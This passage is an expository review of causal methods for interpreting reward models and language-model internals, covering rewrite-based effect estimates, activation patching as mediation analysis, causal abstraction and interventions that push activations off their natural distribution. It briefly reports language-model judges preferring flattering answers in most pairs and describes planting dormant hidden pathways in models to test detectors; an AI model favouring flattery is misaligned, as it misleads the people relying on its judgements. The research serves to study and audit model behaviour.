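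Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They describe a text by the concept T, the features Z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the features ξ that it may change, such as typos. The first assumption is that after a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changed T. The second is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

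r = r₁(T, Z) + r₂(ξ)

For a positive review, the expected difference is then

E[r(x″) − r(x′)] = r₁(1, Z) + E[r₂(ξ″)] − r₁(0, Z) − E[r₂(ξ′)]

= r₁(1, Z) − r₁(0, Z)

The r₂ terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution. What remains is the effect of sentiment with everything else held fixed.

Both assumptions can fail. If each rewrite makes a text slightly more formal, x″ will be more formal than x′, and the difference won't cancel for positive reviews. (The error has the opposite sign for negative reviews, so it would still cancel in the overall average if half the reviews were positive.) A rewriter may also invent details when it lengthens a text and delete them when it shortens one, so these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second assumption can fail because a reward model's score might depend less on sentiment when a review is full of typos. RATE would then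 measure the effect of sentiment in tidy text, which may differ from its effect in the original reviews. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that they always hold.

### Tests on reward models

In their first experiment, Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its reward, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example with typos in 30% of its words, the original had a reward of −7.6. The rewrite, which started with a consonant, had a reward of −5.6, and so did the rewrite of the rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, the plain comparison of averages and the single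 rewrite became more biased as the typos increased, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

A second experiment measured the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The estimate from the plain comparison changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

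They did the same with helpfulness and complexity in a set of 5,148 chatbot answers. At the extreme, every helpful answer was complex and every unhelpful one was simple, so adjustment could not have separated the two effects. Both rewriting methods still gave fairly stable estimates, because they create the missing combinations. But the true effect of helpfulness was unknown, so this experiment could not test whether the estimates were accurate.

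On leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller one for sentiment. The gap matters for claims that reward models favour long answers. NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several suspected biases of an earlier one, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the new model reduced that preference less than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity. RATE is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

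*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to compare people with four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each of five features, the study used 100 questions, with pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. The models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, including 89.5% for list formatting and 60.1% for length. The models disagreed with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. The language-model judges chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

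The length figure doesn't contradict Reber and colleagues, because it measures how often the longer answer wins, not by how much. The comparison with people is also less sensitive to imperfect rewriting than the raw preferences are, because the raters and the models saw the same pairs. An accidental change in wording can't by itself explain why they disagreed.

### What counts as changing only the sentiment

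A deeper problem is that some of the rewrites Reber and colleagues publish change an answer's meaning along with the target concept. When asked to make the sentiment of one answer negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide into a list of what it is "unable to" provide. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The reward may have fallen because the sentiment was negative or because the answer had become false or useless. Rewriting twice can't separate these explanations, because both rewrites change the meaning along with the sentiment.

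In another case, the original was a neutral question about whether someone wanted their folded clothes to be the same size. After two rewrites, the question had become whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". A neutral question has no sentiment to reverse, so the instruction produced a text that hardly anyone would write. Reber and colleagues advise using only datasets where the concept applies to every example. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly checks whether a feature applies to an answer before asking for a rewrite.

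The objection is that "change only the sentiment", like "obesity", covers several different treatments. Reber and colleagues accept that different instructions change different attributes. For example, an instruction to make an answer more helpful may have a different effect from one that also asks for additional relevant information.

Nakamura and Imai say a feature of a text can be a confounder only if it could stay fixed while the treatment changes. In a text about the Hong Kong protests, one can add an argument about American commitments and leave the surrounding sentences alone, so those sentences can be confounders. But one cannot change a passage's ideological orientation without changing its rhetoric, framing and content, so the investigator should define the treatment broadly enough to include those changes.

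Even where other features could stay fixed, an investigator may not want them to. RATE aims to hold everything except the concept constant, which gives a direct effect, while the ideal edit in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also includes the changed attribute's effects on other features, which gives a total effect. The choice between these effects can determine which method looks best.

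In *LIBERTy*, for example, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three artificial datasets, one each of interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and job applications. For each, they wrote down a causal model of at least eight concepts and had GPT-4o turn the concept values into a text. To change a concept, they recalculated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same outline and invented author. In the job applications, changing the applicant's gender could therefore also change their education and work experience.

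They then tested how well different methods predicted the resulting change in a model's output. Asking a language model to edit the text had been the best method on CEBaB, but here its average error was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method, which found similar texts that already had the new value. Using the edits to predict which of two changes had the larger effect gave the right answer 49% of the time, about as often as guessing, while using the matched texts did so 74% of the time. Toker and colleagues conclude that language models had scored well on CEBaB because they edit as people do, and people had written its reference texts.

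This is a fair criticism of CEBaB, but the new test doesn't show that editing is unreliable in general. The editor had no access to the causal model that Toker and colleagues had invented, so it could not determine how education should change with gender. An edit that changes only the gender can be good for estimating a different effect, that of gender with education held fixed.

Toker and colleagues also compared four editing instructions on the job applications. The share of correct comparisons ranged from 49% when the instruction named only the change to 58% when it also told the editor to keep every other concept fixed. They recommend a third instruction, which fixes the concept's causes but lets its consequences vary. It matches their definition of the effect most closely but scored 54%. The editor may have guessed the consequences wrongly, in which case keeping them fixed caused less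 error.

The objection is therefore right that "the effect of sentiment" is an incomplete estimand. The investigator completes it by specifying the instruction and the rewriter, which make the intervention a definite operation on the text. The result applies to that operation. Other instructions may give different results, and running several shows how much the choice matters. If an instruction to be more helpful raises the reward by 1 point, and the same instruction with a fixed word count raises it by 0.4, then much of the first effect depends on letting the answer change in length.

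## When the cause is an activation inside the network

Rewriting a review shows how a reward model's score depends on sentiment, but not which steps inside the model produce that dependence. To find those steps, researchers treat an activation as the cause and the output as the effect. Unlike the input, an activation has a cause inside the network, because the input determines every activation. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, describe the input as a common ancestor of all the nodes in the network. Any activation can therefore correlate with the output without affecting it.

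### An activation that predicts the output but has no effect

The smallest example has one input x, which is 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, and two activations:

h₁ = x

h₂ = x

Ŷ = h₂

In recordings of this network, h₁ predicts the output Ŷ perfectly. But no arrow leads from h₁ to Ŷ, so changing h₁ does not change Ŷ. The correlation comes entirely from the back-door path h₁ ← x → h₂ → Ŷ.

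Adjusting for x blocks that path. Once we know x, each value we could set h₁ to gives a fixed output, so unconfoundedness holds by the same one-line proof as for inputs. But the adjustment formula uses E[Ŷ | h₁ = 0, x = 1], which is undefined because h₁ is never 0 when x is 1. The probability that h₁ = 1 is either 0 or 1 at every value of x, so positivity fails for every input.

Positivity also fails in any deterministic network, because the input determines all the activations. In the Parkinson's data, it failed because one voice measurement was always three times another, and a study with different measurements could have avoided the problem. No choice of inputs can avoid it for activations, because the network's own arithmetic causes it.

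Recordings can't distinguish this network from one with Ŷ = h₁, in which h₁ has an effect of 1 on the output, just as the data couldn't distinguish the two earlier models. Recordings therefore can't identify the effect of h₁, even if we condition on the input, but we can identify it by intervening. If we run the original network on x = 1 and overwrite h₁ with 0, the output stays at 1. If we overwrite h₂ with 0 instead, the output falls to 0.

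Adjusting for less than the whole input is sometimes enough to identify an activation's effect. In a network without connections that skip a layer, the other activations in the same layer block every back-door path. If h₁ copies one input, h₂ copies another, and the two inputs vary independently, then h₁ still varies among runs with the same h₂, so recordings identify its effect. But a layer of a large language model has thousands of activations. Together, the others will usually determine the input, and therefore the value of the activation under study, so positivity fails.

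*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares a ranking of neurons based on interventions with one based on recordings alone. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures a neuron's effect by setting its activation to zero and seeing how much the log probability of the correct answer falls. For the other ranking, it sorts each neuron's recorded values into eight bins and calculates the information gain:

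IG = H(L) − Σ_b P(b) H(L | b)

Here L labels the type of prompt, b is the bin, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the small example, with x as the label, both h₁ and h₂ have an information gain of 1 bit, the highest possible, but only setting h₂ to zero has any effect.

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) nevertheless tried to estimate internal effects from recordings, to find which blocks of two language models carry a prompt's effect on whether the reply is toxic. They grouped the prompts into three topics and weighted the recordings to adjust for topic. After this adjustment, responsibility for toxic replies appeared to be spread over more blocks.

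Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that positivity may fail because the prompt determines the activations. To reduce the problem, they compressed the prompt representations and the activations to 25 dimensions each, so that different prompts are more likely to have similar activations. But this creates overlap by discarding information. If a discarded detail of the prompt affects both the activation and the reply, it becomes a hidden confounder that adjusting for three broad topics won't remove. They plan to disable the blocks they identified and check whether toxicity falls, which would be a more direct test.

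### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals to work out which claims about a network the evidence supports. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
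|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, changing the activations makes it refuse | This change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work for other prompts |

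As h₁ illustrates, an activation can predict an outcome without causing it. Joshi and colleagues give the same explanation for refusal, where an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations under study and whether the model refuses.

Joshi and colleagues also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without extra supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change to the activations, because in a deterministic network we can run the same prompt again with the change, as Vig and colleagues point out. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is harder to verify because it doesn't specify which activations would be different. Joshi and colleagues are right that such a claim needs a statement of what stays fixed.

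In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers often said that an intervention had found "the circuit" for a behaviour, although other circuits might produce it too. The count depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that using these verbs may sometimes be only a convention.

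Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers state their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu report the same result for a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders of that set saw only basic details and abstracts, which rarely show whether a paper has such a section.

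For interventions that replace activations, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the replacement doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen metric reflects the behaviour of interest. We can measure the replacement's effect on the output without these assumptions, but they matter when we use that effect to explain how the network normally produces a behaviour.

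### Activation patching as mediation analysis

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, is a form of mediation analysis. Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through a particular mediator and the part that doesn't. In an example of Pearl's that Vig and colleagues retell, a drug causes headaches, the headaches lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect on the disease is the part that passes through the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest.

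Vig and colleagues apply this to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If we replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, we store the neuron's activation on the "man" prompt, then run the "nurse" prompt with that activation in place of the neuron's own. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. For the direct effect, we run the "man" prompt while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. Vig and colleagues found that much of the effect passed through a relatively small part of the network.

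We can't do this with people. If M(0) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug, the calculation requires Y(1, M(0)), the patient's outcome if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. We can't observe how much aspirin the same patient would have taken in the other situation. Studies of people therefore usually assume cross-world independence:

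Y(a, m) ⟂ M(a*) | C

Here a and a* are different treatments, m is any value of the mediator, and C is the set of recorded covariates. The assumption links outcomes under one treatment to a mediator under another. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that no physical experiment can guarantee it, and *Mediated probabilities of causation* makes the same point about randomised experiments. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which it fails even though the treatment doesn't affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls it the most controversial of the standard independence assumptions.

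In a deterministic network, cross-world independence holds automatically, because both Y(a, m) and M(a*) are constants once we know the two prompts.

Studies of people also need positivity for the mediator. *Applied mediation analyses* states it as P(M = m | C = c, A = a) > 0, so every value of the mediator must be possible for every combination of treatment A and covariates C. A network violates this, since each prompt produces only one value of the activation. But patching doesn't need positivity, because we can compute M(a*) in one run and insert it into another. This gives the indirect effect for each pair of prompts, whereas studies of people can at best estimate an average.

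### Why there are two indirect effects

Even with a fully known graph, "the indirect effect" can mean two different things. Suppose that a is a clean prompt, on which the model gives the right answer, and a′ is a corrupted version that removes the information it needs. We can insert the clean activation into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising, or insert the corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that these measure different quantities. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call them the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE):

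PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between them is the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network receives the clean or the corrupted prompt. (The names are a trap for readers, because Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that is the PIE here, and Vig and colleagues follow him.)

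Two logic gates show how much the effects can differ. Suppose component M and the rest of the network each supply a gate with one input, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

| | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
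| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the AND gate, corrupting M destroys the output, but restoring M alone doesn't bring it back. Restoring M alone does bring back the output of the OR gate, where corrupting M changes nothing because the other signal remains. Someone who tested only corruption or only restoration would conclude that M does nothing in one of the gates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases like the OR gate, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal it, but corrupting both signals at once can, because the output then falls to 0.

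### When the interaction is large

Interactions can occur throughout a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries other information past that component to later layers. Patching the component leaves this other information unchanged, and later layers combine it with the patched output in non-linear ways.

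Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that when the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, the interaction is at most

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

where ‖δ_M‖ is how far the component's activation moves between the two prompts, ‖δ_B‖ is how far the information that bypasses it moves, and K is the greatest curvature of the output over the region between them. The interaction is zero if the output is linear (plus a constant) over that region, or more generally if the effects of the two changes simply add up.

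The toy network from the start shows both possibilities, although its function has a kink instead of a smooth curve. It computes A = max(0, X₁ + X₂), B = max(0, X₁ − X₂), C = max(0, 2A − B) and Ŷ = C − 1. The clean input (3, 1) gives A = 4, B = 2 and an output of 5. The corrupted input (0, 0) gives A = 0, B = 0 and an output of −1. Putting the corrupted B into the clean run raises the output to 7, so the NIE is 5 − 7 = −2. Putting the clean B into the corrupted run makes 2A − B negative, so C stays at 0 and the PIE is 0. If the corrupted input is instead (2, 1), which is much closer to the clean one, 2A − B is positive in all four runs. Both effects are then −1, and there is no interaction.

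Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They measured the NIE and PIE of every attention head, a component that moves information between words, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
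| Indirect object identification, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Indirect object identification, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coat to". The right answer is Anna, the person named only once. Swapping the two names keeps the repetition, but replacing the three mentions with three different names removes it. The lowest correlation in the study was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier.

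Because networks are non-linear, Vig and colleagues were surprised that the total effect in their experiments was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that one of the datasets changed only a single pronoun, so the activations moved very little. But the correlation of 0.603 for gender bias suggests that this won't hold for every set of gender-bias prompts.

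### Backup heads and whole circuits

Neither ranking is enough to find the components that matter. Earlier researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. It includes "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads, some of which take over when the name movers are disabled. The effects below are changes in the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's.

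| Head | PIE | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, a name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L10H10, a backup head | 0.48 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0, a backup head | 0.08 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5, which helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |

The name mover L9H9 acts like an input to an OR gate. It can do a lot by itself to restore the right answer, but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run has little effect. Ranking by NIE therefore undervalues it, along with the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. L5H5 acts more like an input to an AND gate, because its signal that a name is repeated helps only if other heads are also processing the clean prompt. Ranking by PIE leaves eight of the nine heads with such supporting roles outside the top 26.

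A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but not on which part, so a negative interaction alone doesn't show that the head is a backup for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling the name movers and measuring the other heads again. The effect hardly changed for three of the four backup heads with a negative interaction that behave most like name movers. Another backup head, L10H2, had only a small interaction, but its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

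This also makes it risky to add up the effects of individual components. Disabling the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* describes another way effects depend on context. When researchers remove one layer, later layers can compensate, so a layer's direct effect on the output can be uncorrelated with its total effect.

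Methods for finding circuits may look better in tests than they are, because many tests use models with few interactions. Tracr turns short programs into transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Each variable gets a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components usually add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle backup heads.

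Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. NIE measures what the model loses when a component receives the wrong information, and PIE measures how much that component can restore. Joshi and colleagues likewise recommend testing both directions.

### Variables that a learned map defines

So far, the variables have been values that the network computes, and the computation graph determines what each one affects. But a concept may be spread over many activations, so researchers often learn a map from the activations to new variables and intervene on those. The computation graph doesn't contain the new variables, and their effects depend on the map.

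The network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x and Ŷ = h₂ shows how much difference this can make. We can describe its activations with two new variables:

u₁ = h₁

u₂ = h₂ − h₁

We can recover h₁ and h₂ from u₁ and u₂, since h₁ = u₁ and h₂ = u₁ + u₂. In every ordinary run, u₁ equals x and u₂ equals 0. If we run the network on x = 1 and set u₁ to 0 while keeping u₂ at 0, then h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Intervening on u₁ therefore changes the output, although intervening on h₁ does not and the two variables always have the same value. The effects differ because we hold h₂ fixed when we change h₁, but hold h₂ − h₁ fixed when we change u₁.

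Learned maps are central to causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose a network has to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). One algorithm checks each equality and then compares the results. To test whether the network does this, researchers learn an invertible map from a layer's activations to new variables, and assign some of these variables to each equality. They run the network on one input, replace the variables for one equality with their values from another input, convert the variables back to activations, and finish the run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

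Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, this test can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
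- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any such algorithm, some map makes the network match it perfectly on every swap of the kind described above. The activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can calculate the result of each step from the input. After a swap, it can convert the new variables into whatever activations produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

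The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because of limits on the final layer, though they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. The theorem's main limitation is that it proves only that a suitable map exists. Researchers still have to learn the map from a finite number of examples, and they might not find it.

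On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with more flexible ones built from neural networks. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-equality algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were stored. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

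For indirect object identification, flexible maps gave almost perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia language models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, although these can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. A high score can therefore be misleading even when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

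Flexible maps didn't always succeed. On the equality task, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies x₁ and does everything else in one later step. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not complex enough. They also trained maps on indirect object identification with one set of names, and accuracy was low when they tested them with different names. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

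One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more accurate during training, roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the solution. Requiring linearity also doesn't determine what to hold fixed, since the map from h₁ and h₂ to u₁ and u₂ is linear. Restricting the map therefore assumes something about how the network encodes information, and a high score under that restriction doesn't prove the assumption correct.

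*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For the Pythia models, this check would rule out the flexible maps, which scored as well before training as after. Passing the check would not show that the network uses the proposed algorithm, because an incompatible algorithm might score just as well.

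## When an intervention creates activations that never occur

In the network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x and Ŷ = h₂, we measured the effect of h₂ by setting it to 0 while h₁ stayed at 1. The measurement is correct, but it describes the network in a state that no input produces.

Positivity therefore still matters inside a network, although we don't need it to identify an effect. The intervention do(h) has a definite result for any value of h, but that result may not reflect how the model works on its natural distribution, the activations that ordinary inputs produce without intervention. Unrealistic inputs raise the same problem of extrapolation, but unrealistic activations are harder to recognise. An investigator can spot an unrealistic combination in a table of data, such as a pregnant man, but can't tell by looking whether a list of several thousand activations is realistic.

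### How patching leaves the natural distribution

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a disc. Suppose a layer has two activations, and ordinary inputs produce every point in a disc of radius r but nothing outside it. Measured from the centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If we copy the first activation from the first run into the second, we get (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc.

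Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual activations always stays within the set of activations that occur naturally if and only if every value of each activation occurs with every combination of values of the others. If that set is convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The requirement that all combinations occur is the same as positivity's, applied to activations instead of covariates, and activations that depend on the same input will rarely meet it.

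Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move the activations of Llama language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector to the activations, namely the average under one condition minus the average under another.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. The intervention replaces the original activations with the reconstruction.
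- Distributed alignment search (DAS) performs the swaps used to test causal abstraction, with a learned linear map A from activations to new variables.

With h for the activations of the run we change, h′ for those of the other run, and D for a matrix that selects the variables to swap, DAS produces

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)Ah + DAh′]

Researchers train A by gradient descent, with the model's own weights frozen, so that the swap gives the output their hypothesis predicts.

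The measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to coincide with those in another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

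A change in activations is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, replacing (2, 2) with (4, 0) doesn't change that layer's output, even if (4, 0) never occurs naturally. The same is true if later layers use only an activation's sign and the intervention changes only its size.

Divergence is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example has four activations that feed three units:

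unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the activations of the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Inputs in class A produce either (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units, so unit 3 is never active.

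The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 becomes 0.5, so the network switches to class A. The switch comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates, yet a researcher would conclude from it that the vector carries the information the network uses to recognise class A.

A hidden pathway can also change behavior in contexts that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. The patched activations produce class A when the context signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Natural activations produce class C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. Testing the patch only with signals below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

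### The dispute over misleading subspaces

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described one way in which methods such as DAS can find a hidden pathway. DAS can search for a single direction in the space of activations, given by a vector v of length 1. To patch along v, we measure how far the activations of each run extend in that direction and transfer only the difference:

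ĥ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

For the patch to work, v must distinguish the two runs and be able to influence the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that these properties can come from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but nothing later in the network uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to move the dormant one.

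Their toy network has h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output Ŷ = 2h₂ + h₃ always equals x. Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patch | Activations | Output | Distance from the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
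| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |

Both patches produce the output for x = 5, but in the last row h₃ still has its old value. The signal instead reaches the output through h₂, which is zero in every natural run.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object identification task, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each word position separately) that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a model where one passes information to the other, because these layers have many disconnected directions. They consider the residual stream safer, and the direction they found there for the order of the names passed further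 tests.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also object to Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, even h₃ fails this test. Without its disconnected part, the patch along h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

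The same calculation for the mixture of h₁ and h₂ gives 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they say makes the problem worse. In the toy network, though, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the test can't distinguish them, which still supports the objection.

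Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had mainly reported how much the patches narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. A patch can narrow that gap considerably without changing the answer, so the scores could mislead a researcher who didn't also check the answers.

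Researchers also disagree about what counts as the network's own computation. In the toy network, we can describe the output as x − x + x, where the mixture h₁ + h₂ contributes x, the difference h₁ − h₂ contributes −x, and h₃ contributes the last x. On this description the mixture carries the input, but the difference always cancels it. Natural runs fit both descriptions. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancelling pairs are possible, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer on such a path contains one as part of the model's mechanism. This seems right to me, but it is an assumption about how networks are organised, not a result of the patching experiment.

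### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

Real networks don't come with a list of hidden pathways, so researchers couldn't check whether a method for detecting them worked. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted their own in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds to some direction u in the input x̃ of a later layer:

a = max(0, u·x̃ − b)

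They set the threshold b above the highest value of u·x̃ on any of their test prompts, so the pathways are inactive on all of those prompts, but an intervention can activate them. Disabling the pathways and repeating the intervention shows whether its success depended on them.

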